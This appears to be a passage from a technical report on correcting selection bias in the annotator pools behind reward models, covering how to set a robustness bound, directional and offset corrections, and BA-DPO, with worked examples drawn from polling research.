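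This is consistent with the earlier result, which applies only to pairs that annotators judged directly. The calculation used no one's preference between A and B, so the change does not recover a hidden majority. The ranking changed because the bound erases a chain of weak preferences more easily than one stronger preference. A developer should therefore compare the rankings before and after robust training, especially for responses whose order depends on several narrow majorities.

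## Setting the size of the bound

The effect of the robust loss on a pair depends on Γ, and labels from the pool cannot reveal its value, because different populations could produce the same labels. If a developer knew both the pool share and the population share, the smallest Γ that covers the bias would be the largest of four ratios:

Γ needed = max[ q/p, p/q, (1 − q)/(1 − p), (1 − p)/(1 − q) ]

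For a pool share of 0.70, this is 1 when the population share is also 0.70, 1.33 when the population share is 0.60, and 2 when it is 0.40.

Γ can't be tuned reliably by testing several values on held-out data, because the held-out labels come from the same skewed pool. In both experiments by Sahoo and colleagues, error on data like the training data rose with Γ, so picking the value with the lowest error would mean picking no protection at all. The held-out RU loss is no better a guide, because a larger Γ always allows a more severe worst case. Sahoo and colleagues call the choice of Γ a key limitation of their work. Choosing it requires an assumption or data from outside the pool.

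### From group shares

Sometimes a developer knows what share of the annotators belongs to each group but not which annotator belongs to which group. For example, a data-labeling company may report that a quarter of its workers belong to Group 2 but remove group membership from the individual labels. The developer then cannot reweight the labels by group, but the group shares still limit how large the bias can be if the annotators in each group are representative of that group.

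Let group k make up a share s_k of the pool and t_k of the population, and let a_k be the fraction of the group that prefers A. By assumption, a_k is the same for the group's annotators as for its other members. Then

p = Σ s_k a_k and q = Σ t_k a_k

Let M be the largest ratio between a group's two shares, taken either way up. For every group, t_k lies between s_k/M and M s_k. Multiplying by a_k and adding up the groups gives

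p/M ≤ q ≤ Mp

The same steps with 1 − a_k in place of a_k give

(1 − p)/M ≤ 1 − q ≤ M(1 − p)

These are the two conditions that define the bound, so Γ = M is safe for every pair, whatever the groups prefer.

In the two-group example, the ratio is 1.5 for Group 1 and 2 for Group 2, so the safe bound is 2. A bound of 1.33 would be enough for the pair in the example. Its preference for A vanishes at 1.67, so a bound of 2 erases it. The safe bound is larger than this pair requires because the guarantee also covers pairs on which the groups disagree completely. If everyone in Group 1 preferred A and everyone in Group 2 preferred B, the share preferring A would be 0.75 in the pool and 0.50 in the population, and the required Γ would be exactly 2.

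Limiting how much the groups can disagree helps less than one might expect. With two groups, the gap between the pool share and the population share is

p − q = (s₁ − t₁)(a₁ − a₂)

If the groups never differ by more than 40 percentage points, the gap is at most 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. For a pool share of 0.70, a Γ of 1.33 then covers the largest possible shift toward a tie. But if all of Group 1 and 60% of Group 2 prefer A, the pool share is 0.90 and the population share is 0.80. B is then twice as popular in the population as in the pool, so the pair again needs a Γ of 2.

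The group-share calculation has to be done among people with the same recorded characteristics, which can raise the bound. In the earlier example where the dataset recorded age, Group 2 made up 18% of the annotators under 40 but 40% of the population under 40, so the safe bound is 2.2 instead of 2.

Recruitment can also select unusual members of each group, as OpenAI did when it screened applicants for agreement with its researchers. If this selection can change the frequency of an answer within a group by a factor of up to 1.25, the safe bound in the original example rises from 2 to 2 × 1.25 = 2.5.

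If a group is missing from the pool, the bound is infinite because the group's pool share is zero. None of the 28 people described in Anthropic's 2022 pool was 55 or over, so no finite Γ is guaranteed to cover the views of older adults. The developer could combine older adults with people aged 45 to 54, but this assumes that the younger group's preferences represent those of the older group. Recruiting some older annotators would be safer.

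### Benchmarking against a recorded characteristic

Another approach assumes that selection on the unrecorded characteristics is no stronger than selection on the recorded ones. Sahoo and colleagues describe a procedure based on this assumption, adapted from work in economics on omitted variables. The developer picks one recorded characteristic, such as education, and treats it as if it were the outcome. Among people who match on everything else, the developer compares how common each level of education is in the population and in the pool. The largest ratio, after inverting any below 1, is the Γ for education. The developer repeats this for each characteristic and sets the bound to the largest Γ or a high percentile of the Γ values.

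Suppose 60% of annotators under 40 have a degree, compared with 40% of the population under 40. For older people, the figures are 50% and 30%. The largest of the four ratios is 0.50/0.30, so Γ for education is 1.67.

With many characteristics, some combinations contain few people, so the most extreme ratios are mostly noise. Sahoo and colleagues therefore suggest using the 1st and 99th percentiles of the ratios instead of the minimum and maximum. A developer can estimate the ratios with two classifiers that predict whether a person came from the pool or the population, one with education as an input and one without. This requires data on how characteristics combine in the population, not just separate totals for age and education.

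Earlier examples suggest how much the answer can vary. The ratio was 2.8 for people with no more than a high school education in the Household Pulse survey and 7.6 for women in the Xbox poll. (Neither figure adjusts for other characteristics.)

The procedure can also underestimate selection. For PRISM's census-matched samples, a benchmark based on age, ethnicity and gender would be close to 1 even if selection on other characteristics were strong. A developer should base the benchmark on characteristics that the recruiter did not control.

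The benchmark can also be too large, because it measures how strongly selection depends on a characteristic, not how much that characteristic affects preferences. If the dataset in the two-group example recorded group membership, the procedure would give a Γ of 2. Hiding group membership changes the estimated share for A from 0.60 to 0.70, and a Γ of only 1.33 is enough to account for that change. A developer with enough labels can calculate this second figure by estimating the shares with and without the weights for a characteristic. It is a better guide to the effect a similar unrecorded characteristic might have.

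Sahoo and colleagues also suggest comparing two available samples. If a model trained at one hospital works well at another only when Γ is around 2, then 2 is a rough guide to the useful size. A developer could do the same with annotators from two suppliers. But both suppliers may recruit people who enjoy online piecework, and the comparison would not reveal a bias that both groups share.

### Inferring the hidden bias from a proxy

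Survey statisticians have developed a measure that also accounts for how well the recorded characteristics predict people's answers. The analyst uses those characteristics to predict each respondent's answer and calls this prediction the proxy. Population data give the proxy's average in the population, so the analyst can see how far the sample's average proxy is from it, but not how far the sample's average answer is from the population's.

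A sensitivity parameter φ (phi), between 0 and 1, describes how much selection depends on the answer rather than the proxy. At φ = 0, selection depends on the proxy but not on the answer, so ordinary weighting is enough. At φ = 1, it depends on the answer but not on the proxy, and in between it depends on a mixture of the two. The data contain no information about φ.

For a yes-or-no question, the model assumes that each person has a normally distributed leaning and answers yes if it is above zero. If the sample is a tiny part of the population and the proxy varies equally in both, the average leaning in the population differs from that in the sample by

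[φ + (1 − φ)ρ] / [φρ + (1 − φ)] × (proxy gap)

The proxy gap is the difference between the proxy's two averages, in standard deviations. ρ is the correlation, among respondents, between the proxy and the leaning. The multiplier is ρ when φ = 0; 1 when φ = 0.5; and 1/ρ when φ = 1.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A and the proxy's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower in the population than among the annotators. The table shows the estimated share of the population that prefers A, for a moderate proxy and a weak one. The Γ columns start from the share at φ = 0 because weighting already corrects that part of the bias. The Γ values are minimums, since the bias may be larger among some kinds of people than on average.

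| φ | Share if ρ = 0.5 | Γ needed | Share if ρ = 0.2 | Γ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.34 | 0.32 | 2.17 |

*Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates of COVID-19 Vaccine* (Andridge, 2023) tested the method on the Facebook and Household Pulse vaccine surveys. The proxy used only age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, and its correlation with vaccination rose from about 0.25 in early 2021 to slightly over 0.5. The method identified the direction of the bias in every wave of both surveys. Its intervals, which averaged over all values of φ, always contained the official figure, whereas the surveys' own confidence intervals did so only twice. With φ = 0.5, the estimates were close to the truth in every wave of the Facebook survey but overcorrected the early waves of the Household Pulse.

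This success depended on the hidden bias running in the same direction as the visible one. The method always assumes this, because the multiplier is never negative when ρ is positive. The assumption probably held here, because the surveys had too many people from groups with high vaccination rates and perhaps also too many vaccinated people within each group. If the two biases had opposed each other, the method would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

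West and Andridge (2023), in *Evaluating Pre-election Polling Estimates Using a New Measure of Non-ignorable Selection Bias*, applied the measure to 18 polls with known outcomes, nine from American states before the 2020 presidential election and nine from Great Britain before the 2015 general election. In an earlier talk with the same title, West (2022) reported that the measure removed the most bias in 11 polls and standard weighting in 7. Of those 11, a version of the measure using demographics alone did best in 7, the same number as weighting, and a version with extra variables such as party identification or past vote did best in 4.

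The extra variables helped more on a score that also counted statistical uncertainty. The fuller version scored best in 8 polls, weighting in 4 and the unadjusted figures in 4. In two polls, every adjustment moved the estimate away from the result. The University of Michigan Survey Research Center's *Research Highlight* (2025) describes the measure as correcting bias that standard weighting cannot, which is more than these results support.

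Yiadom and Andridge (2024), in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*, show how to rule out extreme values of φ by translating φ into the chance that a person with a given answer would respond. They used the anxiety and depression questions in the Household Pulse, which 17.7% of respondents left incomplete. With φ = 1, about 75% of people with the worst possible score would have skipped the questions, which they considered implausible. They suggested 0.75 as a reasonable maximum for φ, at which nearly half of those people would have skipped the questions. In terms of the bound, the response rate among people with the worst score would be lower than average by a factor of about 3.3 for φ = 1 and about 1.6 for φ = 0.75.

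For preference data, the main difficulty is finding a strong proxy, because demographic characteristics often predict annotators' judgments poorly. A weak proxy leaves a very wide range of possible shares. Even for vaccine hesitancy, where the proxy's correlation with hesitancy was between about 0.33 and 0.42, Andridge's intervals were 30 to 40 percentage points wide on average.

### From a small representative sample

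A developer can also ask a representative sample of the target population to judge some of the pairs. For a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error on a share q is

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

If 60% of 92 people prefer A, the margin of error is 0.10, so the population share is probably between 0.50 and 0.70. A pair with a pool share of 0.70 then needs a Γ between 1 and 1.67. With 1,000 judgments, the range for Γ narrows to about 1.23 to 1.43.

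One pair gives little information about the others, but taking the largest Γ from many pairs exaggerates the bias. Suppose a developer collects 92 judgments on each of 50 pairs, and the pool and population shares are both 0.70 on every pair. There is no bias, but chance alone would typically push the largest estimated ratio to about 1.5. A multilevel model that separates real differences between pairs from sampling noise would give a better estimate.

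The developer does not need a bound for pairs that the sample has judged. If the sample's estimate of the share is 0.60, the matching Γ of 1.33 only reproduces that estimate. If the estimate is 0.80, the matching Γ of 1.5 lowers the robust prediction to 0.55, although the sample showed that the share should rise. The developer should use the sample's estimate directly, at least once it is more accurate than the pool's. When the pool is off by ten points, this takes only about 24 judgments.

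The developer may also be able to use the sample to correct pairs that its members have not judged. If the sample consistently shows that annotators like long answers more than the public does, the developer can adjust the reward model's scores for length on all pairs. The developer can then test the adjusted model on other pairs from the sample and choose a Γ for the differences that remain. A bound is most useful when those differences vary from pair to pair with no pattern that the developer can detect from the sample.

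This all assumes that the sample is representative. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two small surveys, one American and one Indian, that both started from random samples. The median error was 1 percentage point in the American survey and 16 points in the Indian one. The difference may have arisen because people who declined to answer differed from those who took part in ways the weights did not capture. An error of 16 points would be larger than the sampling margin on 92 judgments.

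### With no assumption

Without any assumption about the people who are missing from a sample, they could all hold the same view. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, worked out what this means for opinion polls. If a fraction r of the population would respond and a share p of them supports a candidate, the candidate's support in the population lies between

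rp and rp + (1 − r)

The width of this range is 1 − r, the fraction who would not respond, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

They applied the formula to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% supported Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about the other 98.6%, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Weighting by demographics does not narrow this range, because without such an assumption, respondents could differ by any amount from nonrespondents in the same demographic group.

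Covering this range would require a Γ of about 74 (1 divided by the response rate). For a pool of 1,500 annotators drawn from 250 million adults, the same calculation gives about 170,000. A bound that large would erase every preference on which there is any real disagreement.

Even weak assumptions narrow the range. If between 30% and 70% of the nonresponders support Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If Trump's support is between zero and ten points lower among nonresponders than among responders, the estimate is 49.5% with a margin of 5.1 points.

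Limits in percentage points like these correspond to different values of Γ depending on how the pool splits. A shift of ten points toward B requires a Γ of 1.25 if 60% of the pool prefers A, 1.33 if 70% does and 2 if 90% does. A developer who finds it easier to think in points therefore has to convert the limit separately for each range of pool shares.

The same reasoning is more useful when only one group is missing. Suppose that people over 55 are 20% of the population and absent from the pool, while the pool represents everyone else and 70% of it prefers A. If we assume nothing about older people's preferences, the share of the population that prefers A is between 0.56 and 0.76. A Γ of 1.47 covers this range, whereas the group-share method gave an infinite bound. Even in the worst case, this Γ leaves a slight preference for A. If the pool were unanimous, no finite Γ would allow for older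 people disagreeing.

### Reporting a range

Each method relies on an assumption that a developer cannot confirm from the pool, so the developer should report results for several values of Γ. Dominitz and Manski illustrate this with an imaginary poll in which 2% of the people contacted respond. Of the 1,000 responders, 54% support one candidate. They plot the margin of error against the largest assumed difference between responders and nonresponders. By their formula, the margin includes a tie once that difference reaches about 3.7 points, so a reader who finds a difference of five points plausible should not trust the lead.

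Sahoo and colleagues also report a range of values, using 2, 4, 8 and 16 for hospital stays. These are too coarse for preference data, because a Γ of 16 erases any preference held by less than 97% of the pool. Values such as 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2 would be more informative. The developer should choose them before seeing the results, to avoid picking the Γ that supports a preferred conclusion.

The most useful figure to report is the Γ at which a conclusion changes. In the earlier example where a chain of weak preferences put A above B, B overtakes A at a Γ of only 1.03. A direct preference held by 90% of the pool does not reverse until Γ reaches 5. If hiding education from the dataset changes the estimated shares so much that a Γ of 1.2 is needed to account for it, the ranking of A over B is too fragile to rely on, but the 90% preference still holds.

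Γ can also differ between topics, because the RU loss computes the worst case separately for each prompt and pair of responses. A developer might allow 1.05 for arithmetic, where the choice of annotators should hardly matter, and 1.5 for political questions. Each value needs its own justification, because benchmarks or representative judgments from one topic are weak evidence about another.

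## Adding a known direction of bias

A bound limits the distance between the pool share and the population share but doesn't specify which is higher. The RU loss therefore moves predictions toward a tie, even if the developer has good reason to think the population's preference is stronger than the pool's. Pollsters often have some idea of the direction of their errors, because a panel that overestimated a party in one election may well do so again in the next.

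### A loss with a direction

*A Directional Rockafellar-Uryasev Regression* (Arletti, 2024) extends the method of Sahoo and colleagues to use a known direction of bias. The RU loss works poorly for vote shares because it pulls them toward 50% as Γ grows. For example, if 8% of the people in a poll support a small party, the robust estimate with Γ = 1.5 is 12%. This correction increases the error if the poll had already overestimated the party.

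Arletti adds a direction d, which is 1 if the researcher expects the population average to be above the sample average and −1 if below. The set of plausible populations keeps the bound Γ and adds a second condition, which also applies among people with the same recorded characteristics:

sign(population average − sample average) = sign(d)

For a pair with a pool share of 0.70 and Γ = 1.5, the bound alone allows a population share from 0.55 to 0.80. Adding a known direction splits this range at the pool share and keeps the lower part, 0.55 to 0.70, if d = −1, or the upper part, 0.70 to 0.80, if d = 1.

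The directional loss keeps the threshold network of the RU loss but adds the extra penalty only to errors in one direction. With d = 1, the loss should penalize a prediction that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the model's predictions upward.

### The Italian election test

Arletti tested the method on the Italian national election of September 2022. The polling company Demetra Opinioni supplied five datasets with 15,049 usable responses. Three were small polls from the weeks before the election, which drew mostly on the company's online panel. The largest, with 10,147 responses, was a survey of the whole panel shortly after the vote. The fifth came from 1,289 people who answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in July 2023.

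The models estimated the vote shares of five coalitions. To set Γ and d for each coalition, Arletti used the votes that respondents said they had cast in 2018 and the official result of that election. If a coalition's 2018 voters were overrepresented in the sample, Arletti assumed that its 2022 voters were as well.

Arletti trained each model on every combination of dataset and recorded characteristics and compared its errors with those of the raw sample averages. The score is 1 if the method removed all of the error, 0 if it left the overall error unchanged, and negative if it made the estimates worse.

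| Method | Average score | Runs with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Directional regression | 0.109 | 82% |
| Directional regression, wrong sizes | 0.057 | 69% |
| Directional regression, wrong directions | −0.218 | 12% |
| Directional regression, both wrong | −0.096 | 41% |
| Multilevel regression with post-stratification | 0.042 | 69% |
| Neural network with no assumed bias | 0.018 | 58% |

Directional regression did best, but the improvement was modest. A score of 0.109 corresponds to reducing an error of 10 percentage points to about 8.9. Because the score divides by the raw error, a coalition with a small raw error can strongly affect the average.

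Reversing the directions hurt performance twice as much as the correct directions helped. If a researcher's directions are either all right or all wrong, they must be right about two-thirds of the time for the method to beat the raw averages, and about 80% of the time for it to beat multilevel regression. Wrong sizes mattered less, but this test was mild because Arletti reversed the order of the Γ values, which gives most coalitions another coalition's value but leaves the middle one unchanged.

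The test also had favorable conditions. The biases for most coalitions were similar in 2018 and 2022, and the researcher could measure the 2018 biases against official results. One of the five coalitions, Azione–Italia Viva, was new, so there was no earlier result for estimating its bias. For nearly every preference, annotator pools also lack an earlier result for estimating their bias.

The doctoral thesis *Inferenza con Bias di Selezione Non Ignorabile* (Arletti, 2025) reports that directional regression has its greatest advantage when the characteristics used for weighting predict the answer poorly, or when selection is nonlinear. The method may therefore be more useful for preference data, where demographics are often weak predictors.

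### Errors in the published formula

The first version of the 2024 paper gives the following loss for a prediction h and an outcome y:

L/Γ + (Γ − 1)α + (Γ − 1/Γ)(L − α)₊ × I

Here I is 1 if h − y has the same sign as d, and 0 otherwise. When d = 1, the extra penalty falls on predictions that are too high and pushes them down, which is the opposite of what the paper describes. The indicator should use y − h instead. The code probably worked as intended, since reversing the directions made the election estimates much worse.

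The coefficient of α, Γ − 1, is also wrong. In the RU loss it is 1 − 1/Γ, which makes the weights on the data average 1. With Γ − 1, they average Γ − 1 + 1/Γ, or 1.17 when Γ is 1.5. The derivation mistakenly multiplies by η = Γ/(Γ + 1), the low-loss fraction of the data, instead of the high-loss fraction, 1 − η.

For the pair with a pool share of 0.70 and Γ = 1.5, applying the penalty on the intended side with d = 1 gives the labels for A a total weight of 0.97 and the labels for B a total weight of 0.20. The model then predicts 0.97/1.17 = 0.83, which exceeds the bound's limit of 0.80. With the coefficient 1 − 1/Γ, the weights are 0.80 and 0.20, and the prediction is exactly 0.80.

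These two repairs are not enough when d = −1. The extra weight should then go to the labels for B, but the formula requires extra weight on 40% of the data and these labels make up only 30%, so lowering α reduces the loss without limit. If the threshold network cannot output negative numbers, as Arletti's apparently could not, α stops at 0 and the prediction is 0.51, below the lower limit of 0.55.

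With pairwise labels, a developer can avoid these problems because the bound gives both ends of the range. To train toward 0.80, the developer multiplies the loss on labels for A by 0.80/0.70 = 1.14 and the loss on labels for B by 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. To train toward 0.55, the factors are 0.79 and 1.5. The developer needs an estimate of the pool share (0.70 here), which a single label per pair does not provide.

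### What "upward" means for a pair

In an election, "upward" means more votes for a particular party, but a comparison has no such fixed direction because the names A and B are arbitrary. If the population likes A more than the annotator pool does, it likes B less, so swapping the names reverses the direction.

The direction has a consistent meaning only if the developer orders the responses in every pair by the same attribute, such as length, formality or caution. The developer could call the more cautious response A in every pair. Setting d = −1 would then mean that the population prefers the more cautious response less often than the pool does. If two responses are equally cautious, the assumption gives no direction for that pair, and only the two-sided bound applies.

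Even a well-chosen attribute may not have one direction. The earlier formula for two groups gives the reason:

q − p = (t₁ − s₁)(a₁ − a₂)

Group 1's share of the population minus its share of the pool, t₁ − s₁, is the same for every pair, but the difference between the two groups' preferences for A, a₁ − a₂, can change sign from one pair to the next.

Suppose again that Group 1 makes up 75% of the pool and 50% of the population. One group prefers more caution than the other on medical questions and less on political ones.

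| Topic | Group 1 prefers the cautious response | Group 2 prefers it | Pool share | Population share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Politics | 40% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The same skew in the pool overstates the preference for caution by ten points in medicine and understates it by ten points in politics. If the dataset contains equal numbers of medical and political pairs, the average preference for caution is 0.60 in both the pool and the population. A developer who checked only the average would find no bias, and any single direction of bias would be wrong for half the pairs.

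Using a separate direction for each topic would solve the problem in this example. In general, an attribute gives a reliable direction if the over-represented group likes it more than other groups do on nearly every pair. The developer therefore needs to know who is over-represented and also needs evidence of what those people prefer in the kind of comparison the reward model will learn from.

### Loss and regret on a one-sided range

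Suppose the developer has oriented the pair and trusts the direction. The prediction still depends on which worst-case criterion the developer uses.

Under minimax loss, the prediction is the possible share nearest to a tie. If the population share is known to be between 0.55 and 0.70, the prediction is 0.55, the same as without a direction. If it is known to be between 0.70 and 0.80, the prediction is 0.70, the same as in ordinary training. A known direction can therefore stop the RU loss from weakening a preference by mistake, but cannot make it strengthen one. Arletti's loss strengthens the preference when d = 1 because it trains for the population with the most support for A. For a model that already favors A, that population is the easiest in the range, not the worst case.

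Minimax regret makes fuller use of the known direction of bias. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) explains that subtracting the best achievable loss in each population cancels the loss from noise that no predictor could remove, whereas criteria based on total loss can give noisy cases extra weight. For preferences, that noise is the disagreement within the population.

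The regret formula for a pair follows from the log loss. A model with score gap g has an average loss of −log σ(−g) − qg in a population with share q. The lowest loss that any gap could achieve there is the entropy

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

so the regret is

−log σ(−g) − qg − H(q)

This is a convex function of q, so its maximum over a range from l to u is at one of the ends. If the regret were larger at one end, moving the gap toward the log-odds of that end would reduce it. At the best gap, the two ends therefore have equal regret:

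−lg − H(l) = −ug − H(u)

Solving for g gives

g = (H(l) − H(u)) / (u − l)

If h is the predicted share, then g is its log-odds, log(h/(1 − h)). The slope of the entropy at q is minus the log-odds of q, so the formula makes g the average of the log-odds over all the shares in the range.

For a range of 0.55 to 0.70, the entropies at the two ends are 0.688 and 0.611. The gap is the difference between these entropies divided by the width of the range, 0.077/0.15 = 0.52, and the predicted share is 0.626. The table gives the other cases.

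| Assumed direction | Possible q | Minimax loss | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55–0.80 | 0.55 | 0.679 |
| Population share is lower | 0.55–0.70 | 0.55 | 0.626 |
| Population share is higher | 0.70–0.80 | 0.70 | 0.751 |

Minimax regret hardly changes the ordinary prediction of 0.70 when the direction of bias is unknown. Knowing the direction rules out part of the range of possible true shares, and minimax regret then moves the prediction about halfway into the remaining range, to 0.751. If the true share is 0.80, the average log loss in the population is 0.638 for the RU prediction of 0.55, 0.526 for the ordinary prediction and 0.507 for the minimax-regret prediction with a known direction. The lowest possible loss is 0.500.

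Knowing the direction of bias also lets minimax regret reverse a preference, which the RU loss cannot do on a pair that annotators judged directly. For a pool that favors A, this happens when the range extends further below 0.5 than the pool share lies above it, which requires Γ > p/(1 − p). In the version of the two-group example where only 10% of Group 2 prefers A, the pool share is 0.625 and the population share is 0.45. At Γ = 1.47, the range just includes the population share, but minimax regret still predicts 0.54. The prediction falls below 0.5 only when Γ exceeds 1.67 (at Γ = 2 it is 0.47), so the developer would have to assume a larger bias than the real one to get the ranking right.

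Training with this criterion also requires an estimate of the pool share for each pair, because the range depends on it. A developer could train an ordinary reward model, convert its reward gaps into shares, calculate a new target for each pair and train a second reward model on those targets. Any error in the first model's shares would carry over to the second.

### The cost of a wrong direction

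In the original pair, the pool share is 0.70 and the population share is 0.60, so the correct direction is down. The table compares the population loss under both assumptions, again with Γ = 1.5. Ordinary training has a loss of 0.696, and the lowest possible loss is 0.673.

| Method | Prediction, correct direction | Loss | Prediction, wrong direction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss | 0.55 | 0.678 | 0.70 | 0.696 |
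| Minimax regret | 0.626 | 0.674 | 0.751 | 0.728 |
| Far end of the range | 0.55 | 0.678 | 0.80 | 0.778 |

With minimax loss, assuming the wrong direction only returns the developer to ordinary training. With minimax regret, the correct direction reduces the loss by 0.021, and the wrong one increases it by 0.032 to 0.728, which is higher than the 0.693 of a model that gives both responses the same score. Going to the far end of the range reduces the loss less than minimax regret does when the direction is correct, and increases it much more when the direction is wrong.

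On pairs like this one, a developer who uses minimax regret has to be right about the direction 61% of the time to do better than ordinary training, and one who goes to the far end has to be right 82% of the time. These thresholds depend on the size of the bias, but developers can use them to judge whether an attribute is reliable enough. If caution predicts the direction correctly in only 60% of the pairs with representative judgments, it is not reliable enough for either method.

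### A fixed correction in log-odds

A developer who can estimate the size of the bias as well as its direction can correct the scores directly. Suppose that people who prefer A enter the pool at rate e_A and people who prefer B at rate e_B. The odds of preferring A in the pool are the odds in the population multiplied by e_A/e_B. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds of p = log-odds of q + log(e_A/e_B)

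The last term is an offset. In the two-group example, the pool's log-odds are 0.85 and the population's are 0.41, so the offset is 0.44. During training, the developer adds 0.44 to the gap before calculating the log loss. The model can then fit the pool's labels with a gap of 0.41, which remains when the developer drops the offset after training.

Pollsters already measure bias on this scale. *A New Multinomial Accuracy Measure for Polling Bias* defines a poll's bias toward a party as the log-odds of the party's share in the poll minus the log-odds of its share of the vote. A positive value means the poll overstated the party's share, and zero means the poll matched the result.

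Unlike a bound, an offset moves all the oriented pairs in the same direction, whether that brings them closer to a tie or further from one, and it can reverse a narrow preference. With an offset of 0.44, a pool share of 0.55 becomes 0.44 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.85.

*Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2025) uses an offset of this kind, which the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng developed in 2001 for studying rare events. Cerina and Duch simulated 150 populations of a million people who each chose among three options. People's choices affected whether they entered the sample, as they might on a social network that attracts supporters of one party. Cerina and Duch then used multilevel regression with post-stratification to estimate each option's support in different areas.

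Adding the offset reduced the average bias from 9.3 percentage points above the random-sampling level to 1.5 points above it. Without the offset, uncertainty intervals that should have contained the truth 90% of the time did so 45 points less often than under random sampling. The offset reduced this shortfall to 15 points. The correction kept working well until, on average, fewer than 30% of an option's supporters were available to sample.

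The calculation requires an outside estimate of the true level of support. For the 2020 US presidential election, Cerina and Duch had a language model or human workers infer users' characteristics and votes from their posts on X, then corrected the resulting estimates using national polling averages from the website FiveThirtyEight. The corrected state estimates still overstated the Democrats' margin over the Republicans by 5 to 9 points. FiveThirtyEight's own state forecasts overstated it by 4 points, so part of the remaining error may have come from the polls that supplied the offset.

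After correction, a survey of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where some early annotators also worked, had no average bias on that margin, but its typical error for a single state was still 9 points. One offset can correct the overall level of support without correcting how support varies between places. The same applies to pairs of responses. If only 10% of Group 2 prefers A, the skew in the pool produces an offset of 0.71. Subtracting 0.44 would leave a small preference for A, although most of the population prefers B.

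### Offsets for an attribute

Preference data rarely come with an outside estimate for each pair, so the offset has to apply to a whole class of pairs. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, attach it to an attribute of the responses. Their method changes direct preference optimization by giving annotator k a number θ_k for how strongly they favor responses with the attribute. In terms of score gaps, the probability that this annotator picks A is

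σ(g + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B))

where δ is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for a response without it. If both responses have the attribute, or neither does, the offset disappears. Training estimates the offsets together with the model. A simpler version uses one offset for all annotators and needs no record of who supplied each label.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels determine the differences between annotators' offsets if their assignments overlap enough, but do not determine the average offset. Raising every offset by the same amount and lowering the reward for the attribute by that amount leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. We can therefore learn from the labels that one annotator likes long answers more than another does, but not whether the pool as a whole likes them too much.

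Something else must determine the average. By default, training starts with offsets of zero and a reference model, which is the language model before preference training. In the experiments, the offsets then absorbed most of the annotators' shared preference, and the trained model produced the attribute about as often as the reference model did.

One test used responses signed with gender-coded and race-coded names, judged by 60 simulated annotators with known biases. Another used 30,847 judgments from 227 real annotators and treated length as the attribute. These results are for the smaller of the two main models.

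| Model | Probability of a woman-coded name | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 289 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.96 | 385 |
| BA-DPO, one shared offset | 0.55 | 341 |
| Group-DRO | 0.93 | 390 |

BA-DPO removed most of the simulated bias and a little under half of the added length. Group-DRO, a robust method that gives more weight to the groups the model fits worst, removed very little of either. All the simulated groups favored woman-coded names, so reweighting them could not remove that bias. The same limit applies to any robust method whose plausible populations are all mixtures of the groups in the pool.

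For the race-coded names, one of the three groups of simulated annotators was biased in the opposite direction from the other two. The annotators' average bias was 1.13 in log-odds, but the bias in their combined votes was only 0.70, and the shared offset settled between 0.62 and 0.68. BA-DPO removed 81% of this bias in the smaller model, compared with 89% for the gender-coded names.

Removing a preference for length is harder to judge, because a longer answer is sometimes better. R-DPO, a method designed specifically for length, removed 77% of the added tokens in the smaller model but overcorrected, and the model's implied rewards favored shorter answers. At its published strength, R-DPO shortened answers to 138 tokens and raised the use of Markdown formatting above the level of ordinary DPO. BA-DPO has a related weakness, because it corrects only the attributes the developer declares.

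### Estimating the offset for a population

The default setting of BA-DPO usually removes too much when the reward model should match a population. It treats the annotators' shared preference for an attribute as bias, although the population may have much of the same preference. Suppose that in the two-group example, A is the more cautious response and the responses differ only in caution. Removing the pool's whole preference would reduce the gap from 0.85 to zero, but the population's gap is 0.41. The offset should remove only 0.44, the difference between the pool's gap and the population's.

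Ferrara and colleagues propose a target rate as an alternative. If a model should sign with woman-coded names half the time, that target determines the average offset. They tested this by retraining the ordinary DPO model on its own answers, with a fixed offset and no human labels. The calculated offset reduced the rate from 0.96 to 0.74, because training stopped short of the full correction. After they calibrated the offset on earlier runs, the rate averaged 0.50. A target rate makes sense for names, but nobody knows in advance how often a model should be cautious.

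They also suggest, but leave to future work, estimating the average offset from a few judgments by annotators known to be unbiased. A representative sample of the target population could supply these judgments. The developer would set the offset to zero for members of the sample, estimate the offset for the pool, and train the reward model on both sets of labels. Ferrara and colleagues note that their correction also works for reward models because it is added to the score.

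The sample does not have to be very large if the offset is the same for many pairs. Suppose 60% of the sample's judgments favor the more cautious response, compared with 70% in a much larger pool, and the pairs are otherwise similar. With 100 independent judgments, the estimated offset is 0.44 with a margin of error of 0.40, which is barely enough to establish the direction. With 500, the margin is 0.18, and the population share is probably between 56% and 64%.

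A Γ of 1.1 around the corrected share of 0.60 allows almost exactly this range. After correcting for the offset, the developer could apply the RU loss with that bound, which would lower the prediction from 0.60 to 0.56. The developer would need a larger Γ if the offset varies between pairs, as it did between medicine and politics. The developer should estimate the offset separately for each major topic before using one value for all of them.

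## Carrying the correction through to the policy

The policy is the language model that the developer trains to earn high scores from the reward model. Users see the policy's responses but not the scores, so correcting the scores matters only if it changes what the policy writes.

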